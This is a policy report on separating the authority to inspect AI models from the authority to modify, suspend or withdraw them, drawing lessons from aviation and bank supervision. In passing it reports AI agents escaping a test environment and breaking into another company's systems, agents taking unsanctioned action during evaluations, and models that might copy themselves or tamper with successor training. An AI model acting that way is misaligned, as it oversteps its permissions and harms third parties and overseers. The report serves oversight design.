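# Separating the Power to Inspect AI Models from the Power to Intervene

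## What it means to inspect an AI model and to intervene in it

Governments that oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use two kinds of power. Inspection power is legal or contractual authority to obtain information about an AI model, test it and examine its developer's practices. Intervention power is authority to require a developer, or someone else who runs the model, to modify, restrict, withdraw or shut down the model. One body can hold both powers, or they can be split between bodies. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, treat building, checking and stopping as separate abilities and observe that no structure connects the parties that hold them. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

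### Models, weights and deployment

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as text or code. A vast collection of numbers, called weights, determines how the model responds. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of data, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

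A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but definitions differ on which models qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so its threshold rises as the best models improve. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold that stays the same until legislators amend it. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

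People usually use a model as part of a system, which includes other software such as a chat window and classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who tested only the public version would have measured the classifiers as much as the model.

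A deployed model is one in use by the public, selected customers or the company that made it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release. For example, a model with goals its developer did not intend might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

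How a developer releases a model determines much of what an authority can later do about it. With hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. With open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven steps between a fully closed model and a fully open one, but the largest change comes when the weights can be downloaded. A host can correct the model for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that others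 have already made.

Part of an inspector's work is easiest when a model's weights are open, because anyone can study them without the developer's permission. But these are also the models for which a withdrawal order would achieve least.

### Levels of inspection

The shallowest form of inspection is reading documents about the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documents an outsider might see into four kinds: those on training data, on the settings under which the model will run, on the developer's internal test results and on its safety measures. Each kind can be more or less detailed. For internal test results, the least detailed version is a bare assertion by the company about what it found, while the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers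 try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such an attestation has some value, but the reader still has to trust the company.

At the next level, usually called black-box access, the evaluator puts questions to the model and reads the answers. Sometimes the evaluator also sees the chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its final answer. Queries can reveal dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards, but no set of questions covers everything a user might type, so finding no problems is weak evidence that the model is safe. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may or may not be capable of explaining it.

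Tests with safeguards removed address that ambiguity. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which never went through the training that teaches a model to refuse, or switches off the classifiers around the model. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, since the evaluator sees only outputs, but the developer must provide access that ordinary customers do not get. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal body that tests AI models under agreements with their developers, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

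Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the evaluator change the model's internal states during a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the same terms and adds "outside-the-box" access for contextual information about the model. Deeper access helps evaluators find more. Charnock and colleagues cite tests in which tampering with a model's internals uncovered abilities that queries had missed. But an evaluator who sees enough probabilities can also work out a model's size and architecture, and full access may allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce this risk by giving evaluators access to the weights without handing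 them over, either on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's own servers.

The deepest level of inspection covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to the highest, where auditors can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

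An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with standing, employee-level access inside an AI company, works at this depth. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. As a reason for such deep access, Apollo Research cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The problem arose well before there was a finished model for an outsider to test.

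Companies have started to grant this kind of access by agreement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

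The time evaluators have with a model limits what they can do at each of these levels. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

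### Levels of intervention

The power to intervene in an AI model is different from the technical means of stopping it. Perez describes a switch as an artefact and stopping as a legal and institutional practice that determines who may use the switch and on what evidence. A data-centre operator can cut the electricity to a model without having authority to order others to stop using it, and a ministry may have that authority without having access to the servers.

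The mildest intervention is to require the developer to fix a problem while the model stays in use. The developer may change the model's weights through further training or change the classifiers around the model. Changing the classifiers is usually quicker.

A limit on users or functions leaves the model running but narrows who may use it or what it may do. An authority might confine a model to vetted laboratories or require its developer to disable its ability to act on the open internet. Such limits work only if the developer can tell users or requests apart. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An order's severity in practice may therefore differ a good deal from its severity on paper.

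Suspension temporarily takes a model out of use. An authority may order it as an interim measure, before its investigation has concluded. A suspension needs a rule for how it ends, which Perez finds almost entirely missing from current provisions on stopping AI.

Withdrawal and recall have no built-in end date. Under EU law, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while recall aims to retrieve or disable what customers already have. The difference is slight for a hosted model, because closing the service achieves both, but very large for an open-weight model, where recall is mostly impossible. In either case, the developer can keep using the model internally unless the order also covers that use.

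Deletion destroys a model's weights. A model that is only withdrawn remains on a server, where staff can restart it and intruders can try to steal it. Deletion prevents both if the developer finds every copy, but it also destroys evidence that a later inspector might want.

A halt to development is the most far-reaching measure on the ladder, since it stops the training of models that nobody has used yet. It is the only one that can take effect before a dangerous ability exists. It is also the hardest to justify with test results, because there may be no finished model to test, and the authority then has to rely on forecasts, early versions or what embedded evaluators have seen.

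### Where the line falls

As a working distinction, inspection changes what the authority knows, while intervention changes what others may use or do. Inspection also requires a developer to do things, such as handing over documents or making staff available, but these duties belong with inspection because they exist to inform the authority.

An evaluator who alters a copy of a model is still inspecting it if the copy is used only for testing and customers go on using the original. Fine-tuning a copy on harmful data, for example, is a standard way to find the upper limit of what a model can do. It would become intervention if the authority required the developer to put the altered copy into service.

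Testing can still cause harm. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These were accidents during inspection, and they are a reason to regulate how inspectors work, but the inspectors had not ordered anyone to do anything.

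A public warning is harder to classify. Suppose an evaluation body publishes a finding that a model helps novices attack power grids, and half the model's customers leave within a week. The developer may suffer more than it would under a formal limit. *Who Can Say No?* excludes warnings from its definition of control, on the ground that the capacity to warn, audit or publish does not by itself stop anything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), by contrast, counts a public advisory as an intervention. In its simulation, the "interventions" available to a regulator of AI providers also include ordering an audit and imposing a fine, but none would take a model out of use.

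Under the working distinction, a warning counts as inspection because every customer remains free to ignore it. It could be counted as intervention, since regulators know how publicity affects customers and sometimes publish for that reason. But the classification would then depend on how customers react, which nobody knows on the day of publication. If the law attaches a consequence to a warning, such as a rule that public agencies must stop using the model, the warning becomes a trigger, meaning a finding that permits or requires an intervention. A fine fits neither category well, because it punishes a breach and an authority can use it to enforce a demand for documents as easily as an order to withdraw a model.

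A mandatory test before release divides into several cases. Suppose a law gives an evaluation body 20 business days with each new model.

- If the developer may still release on its chosen date, whatever stage the test has reached, the law confers inspection power, and any delay is a side effect of the work involved.
- If the law forbids release until the test ends, that prohibition is an intervention, though a brief one that requires no adverse finding.
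- If release also depends on the result, whoever judges the result has a licensing power, which is intervention in full.

The working distinction between inspection and intervention classifies legal powers, so it will miss delays that a government obtains by influence alone. A US executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory preclearance of new models. OpenAI nonetheless held back its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request and under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. No authority issued an order, but the public had to wait for the model much as it would have under a suspension.

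### Four arrangements

The two powers can be distributed in four ways. In the second row, a handover is the formal step that passes an inspector's finding to the body that can act on it.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Both powers in one body | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale in the EU. |
| Two bodies joined by a handover | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. |
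| Inspection alone | CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot order changes to them. |
| Intervention alone | The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 under export-control powers, with no inspection regime behind the order. |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order, so the table classifies legal powers rather than departments. A department can have inspectors and still issue orders without any rule linking those orders to the inspectors' findings.

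Most public evaluation bodies outside the United States and China can inspect AI models but not intervene in them. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacked the power to act on its findings. Apart from the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most of these bodies therefore need a developer's consent to inspect a model and depend on another authority being willing to act on what they find.

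## Reasons to divide the two powers and reasons to combine them

The powers to inspect AI models and to intervene can be held by different bodies (a divided arrangement) or by one body (a combined arrangement). The United States has deliberately chosen divided arrangements in transport. In the 1970s, it set up one body to collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes and made another, which investigates transport accidents, independent of every other agency. Neither can order an airline or a regulator to change anything. An AI evaluation body that can inspect but not intervene could likewise be a deliberate design rather than an unfinished regulator.

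### Candour towards an inspector who cannot punish

Inspectors get much of their information from the people they inspect, who usually know best where the problems are. Those people tend to withhold anything that could bring a penalty, so an inspector who cannot punish them should hear more than one who can.

The best-known case comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place. They told their employer, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, wanted a national system for such reports. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that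 the FAA realised its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting to it. It therefore asked NASA, which had no such role, to run the system. The system opened in 1976 and had received more than 558,000 reports by about 2002.

However, the FAA's other programmes weaken the conclusion. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 schemes at 262 operators in which pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems to a partnership that includes the FAA. The agency offers limited immunity to people who report through these schemes, as it does to those who report to NASA. A credible promise not to punish seems to be what makes people candid, and only the enforcer can make that promise, although giving the reports to NASA makes it easier to believe.

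Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that bank managers who want to avoid supervisors' scrutiny will disclose bad news too late. But immunity is harder to offer an AI developer than a pilot. The FAA can redraw a confusing chart without punishing the pilot who misread it. When a developer discloses that its model has a dangerous ability, the hazard is the product itself, so nobody can remove the hazard and leave the product alone. A government could promise not to fine the company, but it could hardly promise to leave the model in service. The argument from candour therefore applies better to staff errors and near misses than to the findings most likely to justify a shutdown.

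It also weakens if the inspector routinely passes findings to an enforcer. CAISI has no power to intervene, but a cautious developer may bear in mind that it belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The cost of owning a shutdown

One argument for dividing the powers is that an inspector can write what it believes if it does not also have to decide whether to intervene. A shutdown brings lawsuits, angry customers and awkward questions about why the authority allowed the model in the first place. A body that would have to order the shutdown knows this while writing its findings, so it has a reason to call a result inconclusive when a clearer finding would oblige it to act.

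Economists who study banks call this reluctance forbearance, meaning that an authority chooses not to use a power even though it has grounds to. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison, 2013) describes one source of it. When a bank fails, depositors lose confidence in the regulator that licensed it, and so in the other banks that regulator oversees. They may then withdraw money from banks that have no connection with the first. In that model, the regulator's best choice can be to quietly tolerate the failing bank. An AI authority that had cleared six models and then withdrew one would face a milder form of the same problem, because customers would have reason to doubt the other five.

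Kahn and Santos (2001), in *Allocating bank regulatory powers*, find that a single bank regulator monitors too little and may be too lenient with weak banks. One of their remedies is to let the deposit insurer close banks and to have it insure emergency loans as well. The insurer then has a strong incentive to act early, because it bears the losses if a weak bank stays open. This remedy goes beyond taking the power to intervene away from the inspector, since it gives that power to the body that bears the losses from delay. It is hard to name an AI authority with the same incentive, since none has to compensate the victims of a model it left in service.

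There is also evidence that findings vary with the institution that makes them. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares state and federal supervisors, who examine the same US state-chartered banks in turn on a fixed schedule. It reports that federal supervisors lower a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors do. The study does not test the effect of dividing the two powers, because it compares two supervisors rather than a supervisor and an inspector that has no power to intervene.

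Even when the powers are divided, whoever orders a shutdown still bears the consequences personally, so a reluctant decision-maker can fail to act on an honest report. A combined body can also fail to act on its own staff's concerns, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for a time with the Davis-Besse reactor, but a separate inspector's published report at least lets outsiders see what the decision-maker has declined to do. Separation can also give an inspector reason to raise the alarm too often, if the inspector will be blamed for a missed flaw but not for a needless shutdown.

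### The investigator's first theory

Investigators form a theory early and may then read later evidence in its favour. If the same people also decide the case, nobody tests the theory before it becomes an order. US courts have considered this argument for decades, mostly under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

The leading case is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, for suspected misconduct that included practising under another name and splitting fees. The board then scheduled a hearing at which it could itself suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that combining investigation and judgment does not "without more" violate due process. A challenger must overcome a presumption that officials are honest and show that,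 given ordinary human psychology, the risk of prejudgment is too great to allow.

The justices called the worry substantial and observed that Congress had chosen arrangements ranging from complete separation to almost none. They also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court let the Civil Aeronautics Board review the suspension of a pilot's rating after the board had blamed him for a crash in its accident report.

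The rule is stricter for individuals. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not hear a case he had taken part in years earlier as district attorney. Vollmer (2018) argues in *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* that agency heads who vote to bring charges should likewise stay out of the later judgment, but that the agency as a whole could still do both jobs.

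Congress took a middle course for most federal agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act's rule on formal hearings, *5 U.S.C. § 554. Adjudications*, bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, except as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court described this as a separation within a single agency. In a case about deportation hearings, the U.S. Supreme Court described the practice that Congress wanted to end: an inspector might question the witnesses, present the government's evidence, add a new charge and then draft the proposed decision.

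The exceptions to the Act's rule would matter for AI. The rule does not bind agency heads or apply to applications for initial licences. If Congress ever required a licence before a model's release, the officials who tested the model could also advise on whether to approve it. The hearing rules also do not cover decisions that rest solely on "inspections, tests, or elections". That exception might cover an order that followed automatically from a failed test, but probably not one that weighed the test result against the burden on the model's users.

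Dividing the powers also gives the inspector some procedural freedom. In *Hannah v. Larche*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Civil Rights Commission's procedures because the commission only found facts and did not adjudicate. By the same reasoning, a body that only tests models could follow less formal procedures than one that can withdraw them.

The case for an outside decision-maker is weaker than it first appears. Wisconsin's board addressed most of the worry with a small change. After the lower court's ruling, it assigned one member to investigate each case and kept the other members out of the investigation.

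### Capturing one body or two

One argument for dividing the powers is that a company would have to win over two bodies instead of one. A company gains from a friendly regulator and usually has something to offer in return, even if it is only good relations and future jobs.

The economic theory starts with *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). A principal, such as a government, hires a supervisor to watch an agent, such as a contractor. In Tirole's illustration, the agent makes some faulty parts, and the supervisor checks a sample and reports the number of faults.

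If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, she can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and tie the agent's pay to the supervisor's reports. Each reported fault lowers the agent's pay, so if the two can trade favours in secret, they can gain by hiding faults and sharing the money saved. In the extreme version of the example, the supervisor's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire him.

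Tirole expects inspectors and the people they inspect to trade mostly non-monetary favours, and he argues that long relationships make these bargains easier to keep. He sees this as one reason governments use independent inspectors and move them between posts. An embedded evaluator who spends years inside one AI company would have this kind of long relationship.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, extend the idea to several regulators, none of whom can be assumed to serve the public. Splitting tasks and means of monitoring among them can reduce each one's discretion to act wastefully. Competition between them also makes collusion easier to prevent, under certain conditions on the secret offers they make to the firm. However, in a related model, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that having two regulators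 reduces economic efficiency as well as what a firm earns from its private information.

These results support having two inspectors more clearly than they support separating inspection from intervention. If intervention requires one body to report a problem and another to act on it, a developer can avoid a shutdown by capturing either body, since a lenient inspector will report nothing and a lenient decision-maker will ignore what is reported. The same arrangement does offer good protection against a government that wants to shut down a disfavoured company without cause, because both bodies would have to cooperate.

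### Findings without consequences

One reason to combine the two powers is that recipients may ignore findings if the inspector cannot compel them to act. Fixing or withdrawing a model is expensive, while ignoring a recommendation may have no consequences, so recipients are most likely to ignore the findings that matter most. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies need "a supervisor, not an evaluator". They point out that bank supervisors can move from a question to a warning to an order, and that banks take a warning seriously because they know an order may follow.

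US aviation has divided the two powers for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues orders. The board began work in 1967. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress made it a separate body in 1974, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has operational and regulatory duties that an investigation may call into question. The FAA doesn't have to carry out the board's recommendations, but it must formally respond and explain what it is or is not doing.

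Recipients accept most of the board's recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Those figures cover all recipients and count a small change to a manual the same as a costly redesign. Some refusals are also a proper result of dividing the powers. The U.S. Department of Transportation has described the board's recommendations as the ideal, which the FAA must by law weigh against practical realities. The National Academies add that the FAA has to compare costs and benefits before it turns a recommendation into a regulation, and that disagreement between the two bodies can be healthy when it tests opinions.

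A recent accident shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of the arrangement. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on a route that ran close to a runway approach. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that an earlier near miss had led to a working group on helicopter traffic, which recommended moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and failed to act in time.

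The FAA thus had both the information and the power to close the route, but used neither in time. The NTSB's official probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on recommendations. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it much harder to write that. After the crash the board urgently recommended closing part of the route, and the FAA did so. Other changes have come more slowly. The board issued 50 recommendations in January 2026, and six months later its chairwoman complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was no closer to closing many of the gaps.

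Banking offers better evidence for combining the powers. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that US supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy. Supervisors also make troubled banks recognise losses, take enforcement action against them and eventually close those that fail. Combining the powers allows supervisors to act on what they find, but does not ensure that they will. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves cite Switzerland's financial supervisor, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. US supervisors also had concerns about Silicon Valley Bank before it failed the same year.

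### Handovers, lost knowledge and blame

Even a willing decision-maker depends on what the inspectors pass on. A handover takes time, and a written report leaves out much of what the inspectors know. A report on an AI model might leave out which tests they abandoned, or which of the developer's explanations they found unconvincing.

The inspector may also withhold information. In Repullo's model of emergency lending, published in 2000, the central bank should decide on loans to troubled banks when their shortfalls are small, and the deposit insurer should decide when they are large. Kahn and Santos's comment on the paper, which shares the title *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?*, addresses a common assumption in such work, that regulators willingly share what they know. They argue that the conflicting goals that lead two regulators to different decisions also give each a reason to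 withhold information. For example, a regulator that expects the other to overreact may prefer to say nothing.

*Systemic Risk and Optimal Regulatory Architecture* (2016), an IMF working paper, has a related finding about banks whose failure would endanger others. When there are several regulators, one that can learn how important such a bank is may have little incentive to find out and tell the others. Under some conditions, a single regulator therefore makes the system safer.

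Two bodies can also blame each other. When each has only part of the information, each can regard the remaining danger as the other's responsibility. Before the Washington collision, the FAA managed the airspace and the Army ran its own helicopter flights. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the failings in how the two managed risk.

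Rules for the handover can address some of these objections. Because the FAA must answer each recommendation in writing, it is clear who decided not to act. An investigator can also issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did in 2025. Merging the bodies would not remove every delay, since some delays occur without a handover between public bodies. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's own agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

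### A worked example

This invented example shows how several of these arguments interact. Suppose 1,000 models come before an authority and 50 of them have a serious flaw. A test that flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones would flag 45 flawed models and 95 sound ones. Only about 32% of the 140 flagged models would then have a serious flaw. The test is fairly accurate, but most of the flagged models are sound because sound models are so much more common.

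If a model has a flaw with probability *p*, and leaving a flawed model in service does 5 units of harm, then leaving the model alone does 5*p* units of harm on average. Shutting it down does 1 unit of harm whether or not it has a flaw, so shutting it down is better when 5*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above 20%. A flag raises the probability to 32%, so the authority should shut the model down.

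Now suppose the authority itself also loses 1 for each shutdown, through lawsuits and criticism. It will then act only if 5*p* is greater than 2, which requires a probability above 40%. The probability for a flagged model is lower than that, so the authority does nothing. Over the 1,000 models, the public would lose 250 if the authority never acted and 165 if it acted on every flag: 140 from the shutdowns and 25 from the five flawed models that the test missed.

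Having a separate inspector report the 32% honestly would not change this decision. Publishing the figure could change it, if leaving a flagged model in service embarrassed the authority enough. In this example, the embarrassment would have to be about 0.4 times as bad for the authority as a shutdown.

Adding a second test makes a larger difference. Suppose two bodies test each model and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Under a two-key rule, a kind of rule also found in banking law, both bodies must agree before an intervention. Alternatively, a flag from either body could trigger a shutdown.

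| Rule | Flawed models stopped (of 50) | Sound models stopped (of 950) | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Act on one test | 45 (90%) | 95 (10%) | 165 |
| Both tests must flag | 40.5 (81%) | 9.5 (1%) | 97.5 |
| Either flag is enough | 49.5 (99%) | 180.5 (19%) | 232.5 |

Requiring both flags does the least harm here, because it spares nearly all the sound models. A model with two flags has an 81% chance of being flawed, which is high enough to persuade even the reluctant authority to intervene. When one test flags a model and the other passes it, the results cancel out and the probability of a flaw returns to 5%. Shutting down a model on a split result is justified only if a missed flaw does more than 20 times as much harm as a shutdown. People who expect a flawed frontier model to cause a catastrophe may well think the harm is that large, in which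 case they should prefer the rule that lets either body act.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the two bodies may use the same published tests or rely on the same documents from the developer. Suppose the second test repeats the first one's result half the time and is independent otherwise. Requiring two flags then catches 85.5% of flawed models but also stops 5.5% of sound ones, and the chance that a twice-flagged model is flawed drops from 81% to 45%. If the second test always repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the cost returns to 165.

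Delay can cancel the benefit too. Suppose the second test takes a month, and a flawed model does a third of its total damage in that time. Waiting for the second flag then adds 67.5 to the loss under the two-key rule. The total is again 165, the same as acting on the first flag alone. If more than a third of the damage falls within that month, waiting is worse than acting on the first flag.

The authority can avoid most of that loss with an interim measure, suspending a model on the first flag and letting it return if it passes the second test. Ninety models would be suspended and then return to service. If a month's suspension causes a tenth of the loss of a shutdown, this adds 9 and brings the total to 106.5. The saving depends on the authority lifting the suspension promptly when a model passes.

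## How bank supervision divides examination from closure

US bank supervision combines inspection and intervention for most of a bank's life and separates them as the bank nears failure. The agency that examines a bank can also order it to change how it operates. Closing a bank usually takes two bodies, one to end its right to operate and another to take over what remains. Official inquiries have investigated the worst failures in detail, so one can ask in each case whether the supervisor lacked knowledge, power or the will to act.

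### From examination to formal order

Every US bank operates under a charter, a licence from a state or the federal government, and the charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state's banking department charters state banks and shares their supervision with either the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC also insures deposits at nearly every bank, including those it doesn't supervise, so it can lose money when any of them fails.

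Suppose a state bank has $1 billion in assets, mostly property loans, and $60 million of its owners' money. It sends accounts to its supervisors every quarter, and examiners visit every 12 or 18 months. They read loan files, question managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Supervisors call the rating CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can block a merger.

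On the first visit, the examiners find that the bank lends to developers without properly checking their finances. They rate the bank 2 and send its directors a private finding, called a matter requiring attention. By the next visit, little has changed and some of the loans have gone bad. The rating worsens to 3, and the directors sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal commitment to fix the problem. When the directors don't keep that commitment, the rating worsens to 4 and the supervisor turns to formal orders.

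A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the main powers. A supervisor can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice". If the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent or weaken it before the case is over, the supervisor can issue a temporary order at once. Reckless conduct can bring daily fines. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

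### Capital thresholds and the 90-day clock

Up to this point, the supervisor can choose whether to act. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and some went on to lose far more. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, rules that require particular interventions as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

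| Category | Total risk-weighted capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisor must go further, for example by forcing a sale of shares |
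| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Closure within 90 days unless two agencies agree otherwise |

A risky loan counts as a larger asset than a safe loan of the same size in the risk-weighted ratio, but not in the leverage ratio. Banks must also meet two narrower ratios that are not in the table.

The last category depends on tangible equity, which is core capital plus certain preferred shares. The U.S. Code's *12 USC 1831o* lets federal agencies set the threshold anywhere between 2% of total assets and 65% of the minimum leverage requirement. That requirement is 4%, so the upper limit is 2.6%. The agencies chose the bottom of the range, and the FDIC manual chapter *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) gives the threshold as 2.0%.

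If the invented bank writes off $42 million of loans, it has $18 million of equity against $958 million of assets, or 1.9%. It still owns slightly more than it owes, so closing it now should cost the insurer less than waiting until the equity is gone.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, its federal supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it for a time. The supervisor can do something else only if it documents its reasons and the FDIC agrees, and that decision lapses after another 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized roughly a year after crossing the threshold, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

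This is a two-key rule in reverse, since two bodies must agree to avoid an intervention and a disagreement between them leads to closure. It is meant to curb forbearance.

### Closure and the receiver

The chartering authority, here the state's banking department, normally closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC then takes control of the bank's property and deals with its creditors. In some circumstances, federal law also allows the FDIC to become receiver of a state bank without the state's agreement, so a reluctant state cannot protect a bank indefinitely.

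FDIC staff often spend weeks quietly looking for a buyer before a bank is closed. The chartering authority typically closes the bank on a Friday, and its branches reopen the next week under the buyer's name. If there is no buyer, the FDIC pays depositors up to the insured limit of $250,000 each. The owners can sue only after the closure, and a court generally cannot stop the receiver's work while the case is pending.

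Closure is therefore less disruptive for customers than it sounds. An authority has less reason for forbearance, or postponing a closure, if people can still use their money on Monday.

### Washington Mutual and the insurer's backup powers

Since the FDIC pays for failures at banks that other agencies supervise, Congress gave it backup powers over those banks. It can conduct its own special examinations. It can also take enforcement action, but it must first recommend the action to the main supervisor and allow 60 days for a response. If the supervisor does nothing, FDIC staff must ask their board to act. In an emergency they can skip the wait, but they still need the board's agreement.

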